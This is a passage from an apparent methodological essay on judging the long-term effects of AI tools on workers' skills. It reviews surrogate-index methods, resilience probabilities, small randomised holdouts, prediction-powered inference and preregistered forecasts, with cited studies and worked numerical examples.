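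Hsiao, Tian and Parast examine how easily a predicted late effect could have the wrong sign. They start with a completed study that measured both the early and the late outcome, and fit a curve linking the two in each treatment group. They then bend the curves at random several hundred times and use each version to predict the late effect from a new study's early results. The "resilience probability" is the share of versions in which the late effect is harmful, so a low figure is reassuring despite the name. They also report a bound that the late effect exceeds in 90% of the versions, and the range of bending for which that bound stays at or above zero.

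In their example, the surrogate is a count of immune cells and the primary outcome is the amount of HIV in the blood. The resilience probability was 1.4%, but that figure depends on how far the researchers chose to let the curves bend. Their formula implies that doubling the typical size of the bends would raise the probability to about 14% and push the bound below zero. A reader who doesn't know how much a new AI system might change the curves can't tell which figure to believe.

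Hsiao and Parast remove some of that freedom by estimating the typical amount of bending from several past studies. They tried this on a schizophrenia trial, treating each psychiatrist's patients as a separate study and using a shorter symptom questionnaire as the surrogate for a longer one. They held back two of these small studies. In one, the new drug looked better on the short questionnaire and worse on the long one, and the estimated risk of a paradox was 15%. In the other, the drug looked better on both, and the estimated risk was 2%. The study with the paradox correctly got the higher estimate, but the standard errors were 35 and 31 percentage points, so the difference is far too uncertain to guide a decision.

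The shape of the curves also matters. In one simulation with a true risk of 7.8%, flexible curves gave an average estimate of 8.2%, while straight lines gave 84%. Unlike the index, both resilience methods fit a separate curve for each treatment group, so they can allow for a harm that bypasses the surrogate if that harm appeared in the earlier studies. But they require such studies, and the new study must not differ from them by more than the method allows. For a chatbot with persistent memory, there might be no suitable earlier studies.

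A simpler response is to report how large a bypass would have to be to change the conclusion. *A Sensitivity Analysis of the Surrogate Index Approach* (Fan, Manzanares and colleagues, 2026) works out the range of possible late effects when the no-bypass assumption fails but the link between early and late outcomes is unchanged. Athey and colleagues also give limits for a bypass of a given size. The firm could have reported a predicted gain of 5 points that stays positive as long as AI does not change later skill by more than 5 points through some other route. A manager who knew that staff were practising less might have doubted that condition.

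### Checking against older technologies

Researchers can test an early measure on changes whose late outcomes they already know. Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023) did this in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, using nine long randomised trials in development economics. They compared a surrogate index's predictions of late effects with the effects the trials found. According to an online summary of the paper, the index underestimated positive late effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average, and its standard errors were about half the size of those from the real outcomes. The index's error in estimating treatment effects had no clear relation to how accurately it predicted late outcomes in the older records, so a strong correlation between early and late results is poor evidence that an index will estimate treatment effects accurately.

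The researchers suggest treating the index as a reasonable lower limit on the benefit, but that rule would be dangerous for harms. They suspect that missing surrogates contribute to the error, and a missing surrogate could also make the index understate a harm.

*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports a more favourable check, in which estimates from a surrogate index became indistinguishable from those based on actual 18-month revenue after the first month of data. Sigerson and colleagues caution that the paper's comparison of the decisions each method would lead to had little statistical power. *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (2025) adds that one accurate prediction doesn't imply accuracy in other studies, and recommends judging an index across many trials. Even a perfect record can be weak evidence, because an index that got the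 sign right in nine out of nine randomly chosen cases could still have a true failure rate as high as 28% at the usual 95% confidence level.

For AI, the older cases could include autopilots, satellite navigation and earlier decision-support software. A researcher might ask whether a short unaided test in the first months would have predicted which pilots later lost manual skill. Passing would show that the measure responds to a real kind of deskilling, which a test on planted drift cannot show. It would not show that the measure can detect a loss of judgement from using a system that also explains its answers, or growing attachment to one that offers company. Failure would be more informative, because a measure that misses a known loss from a simpler tool is unlikely to catch a subtler one.

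### Small holdouts that start early

A randomised holdout gives researchers real late outcomes to compare with their predictions, and it need not be large. If the group with AI is much bigger, a holdout of about 200 people has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, and one of about 3,100 has the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.05. Starting early matters more than perfecting the design, because researchers cannot go back and collect data from the years they missed.

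People usually join an experiment at different times, so the first late outcomes arrive while most participants are still waiting for theirs. Suppose staff enrol at a steady rate and the late outcome takes two years. After two and a half years, it will be known for 20% of those enrolled. Chen studies a method called prediction-powered inference, which uses these early arrivals to correct the index:

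$$\hat\tau = \hat\tau_{\text{actual, early}} + \lambda\left(\hat\tau_{\text{predicted, all}} - \hat\tau_{\text{predicted, early}}\right)$$

The first term is the real late effect among people whose outcomes have arrived. The bracket is the effect the index predicts for everyone minus the effect it predicts for those people, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight this adjustment gets. For example, if the index predicts a gain of 5 points overall and 4.5 among those people, but their actual result is a loss of 7.5, the corrected estimate with $\lambda = 1$ is $-7.5 + 0.5 = -7$. The index still makes the estimate more precise without determining its sign.

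The correction works if the people with known outcomes are a random sample of everyone. If they are the earliest to enrol, they may differ from those who come later, and they may have used an older model. In Chen's simulations, the method failed when the treatment's effect changed during enrolment. Such changes are likely when developers update an AI system every few months. The method can also fail when the late outcome is rare. In one data set with few purchases, the 95% intervals contained the true effect only 85% of the time.

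*Causal Effect Estimation Under Uncertain Statistical Surrogacy* (Liu, Levis and colleagues, 2026) offers another way to use partial outcomes. The method starts with an estimate that doesn't need the no-bypass assumption, compares it with several that do, and picks the one with the smallest estimated error. In large samples, the method should perform about as well as the first estimate or better. When some outcomes are missing, it requires that people with and without known outcomes be alike after accounting for treatment, background and early measurements.

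A holdout that shows no loss after two years would be strong evidence against a large loss within that time, for that system and those people. It would not rule out a decline in year five, or harm to something both groups share. A new model would need a new comparison, but the old holdout would still show whether the early measures predicted the late results for the old model.

### Agreement between unlike measures

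A hospital could compare several early signs, such as planners' speed without AI, the share of deliberately flawed plans they catch, and how quickly they regain their speed after a month of practice. If each sign has a 30% chance of missing a real decline, and the errors are independent, all three will miss it 2.7% of the time. But if all three are measured on familiar cases and the decline affects only unfamiliar ones, they could all miss it. Agreement among three different tests is better evidence than agreement among three surveys about confidence, but it can't rule out a decline that none of the tests can detect.

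Chen tested a formal version of this check, which raises a warning when the surrogate index and the corrected estimate disagree by more than chance would explain. The test used an email marketing experiment with 64,000 customers, where the true effect was known and Chen hid most of the outcomes. The index was wrong by about 25%, and its 95% intervals contained the true effect only 7% of the time, but the check raised a warning in only 11% of the runs. It did detect a similar failure in an experiment with 14 million users. In Chen's simulations, however, a range of errors was big enough to ruin the index but too small to trigger a warning. Larger samples shifted this range towards smaller errors but did not eliminate it.

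Disagreement between measures is more useful than agreement. If planners become faster with AI but catch fewer flawed plans, the hospital has a specific reason to investigate well before it knows how patients fare. If none of the measures shows a change, that is reassuring only to the extent that they would have detected a real one.

### Predictions registered in advance

Researchers who wait until the late outcomes arrive to choose an early measure can usually find one that would have predicted them. They can avoid this by publishing their forecast first, along with the measure, the method of analysis, the test date and the result that would count as a failure. Chen recommends choosing the main analysis in advance, and the study's reliability figures apply only to a single review date fixed beforehand.

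The forecast has to be precise enough to be proved wrong. If reversals are rare, a forecaster who always predicted that "AI users will not be worse off after two years" would usually be right without measuring anything. A better forecast would be that AI users will score between 4 and 8 points below the holdout on an unaided test of unfamiliar cases. People who disagree about which goals matter can each register the outcome they care about.

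Researchers can also test part of the forecast before the final outcome arrives. They could use data from the first two months to predict unaided skill at month 6, check the result, and then predict month 12. Athey and colleagues similarly recommend validating an index on intermediate outcomes. Repeated success would show that the measure can track change over those intervals, and that nobody adjusted it after seeing the results. This would be weaker evidence about a loss that begins only when experienced staff retire.
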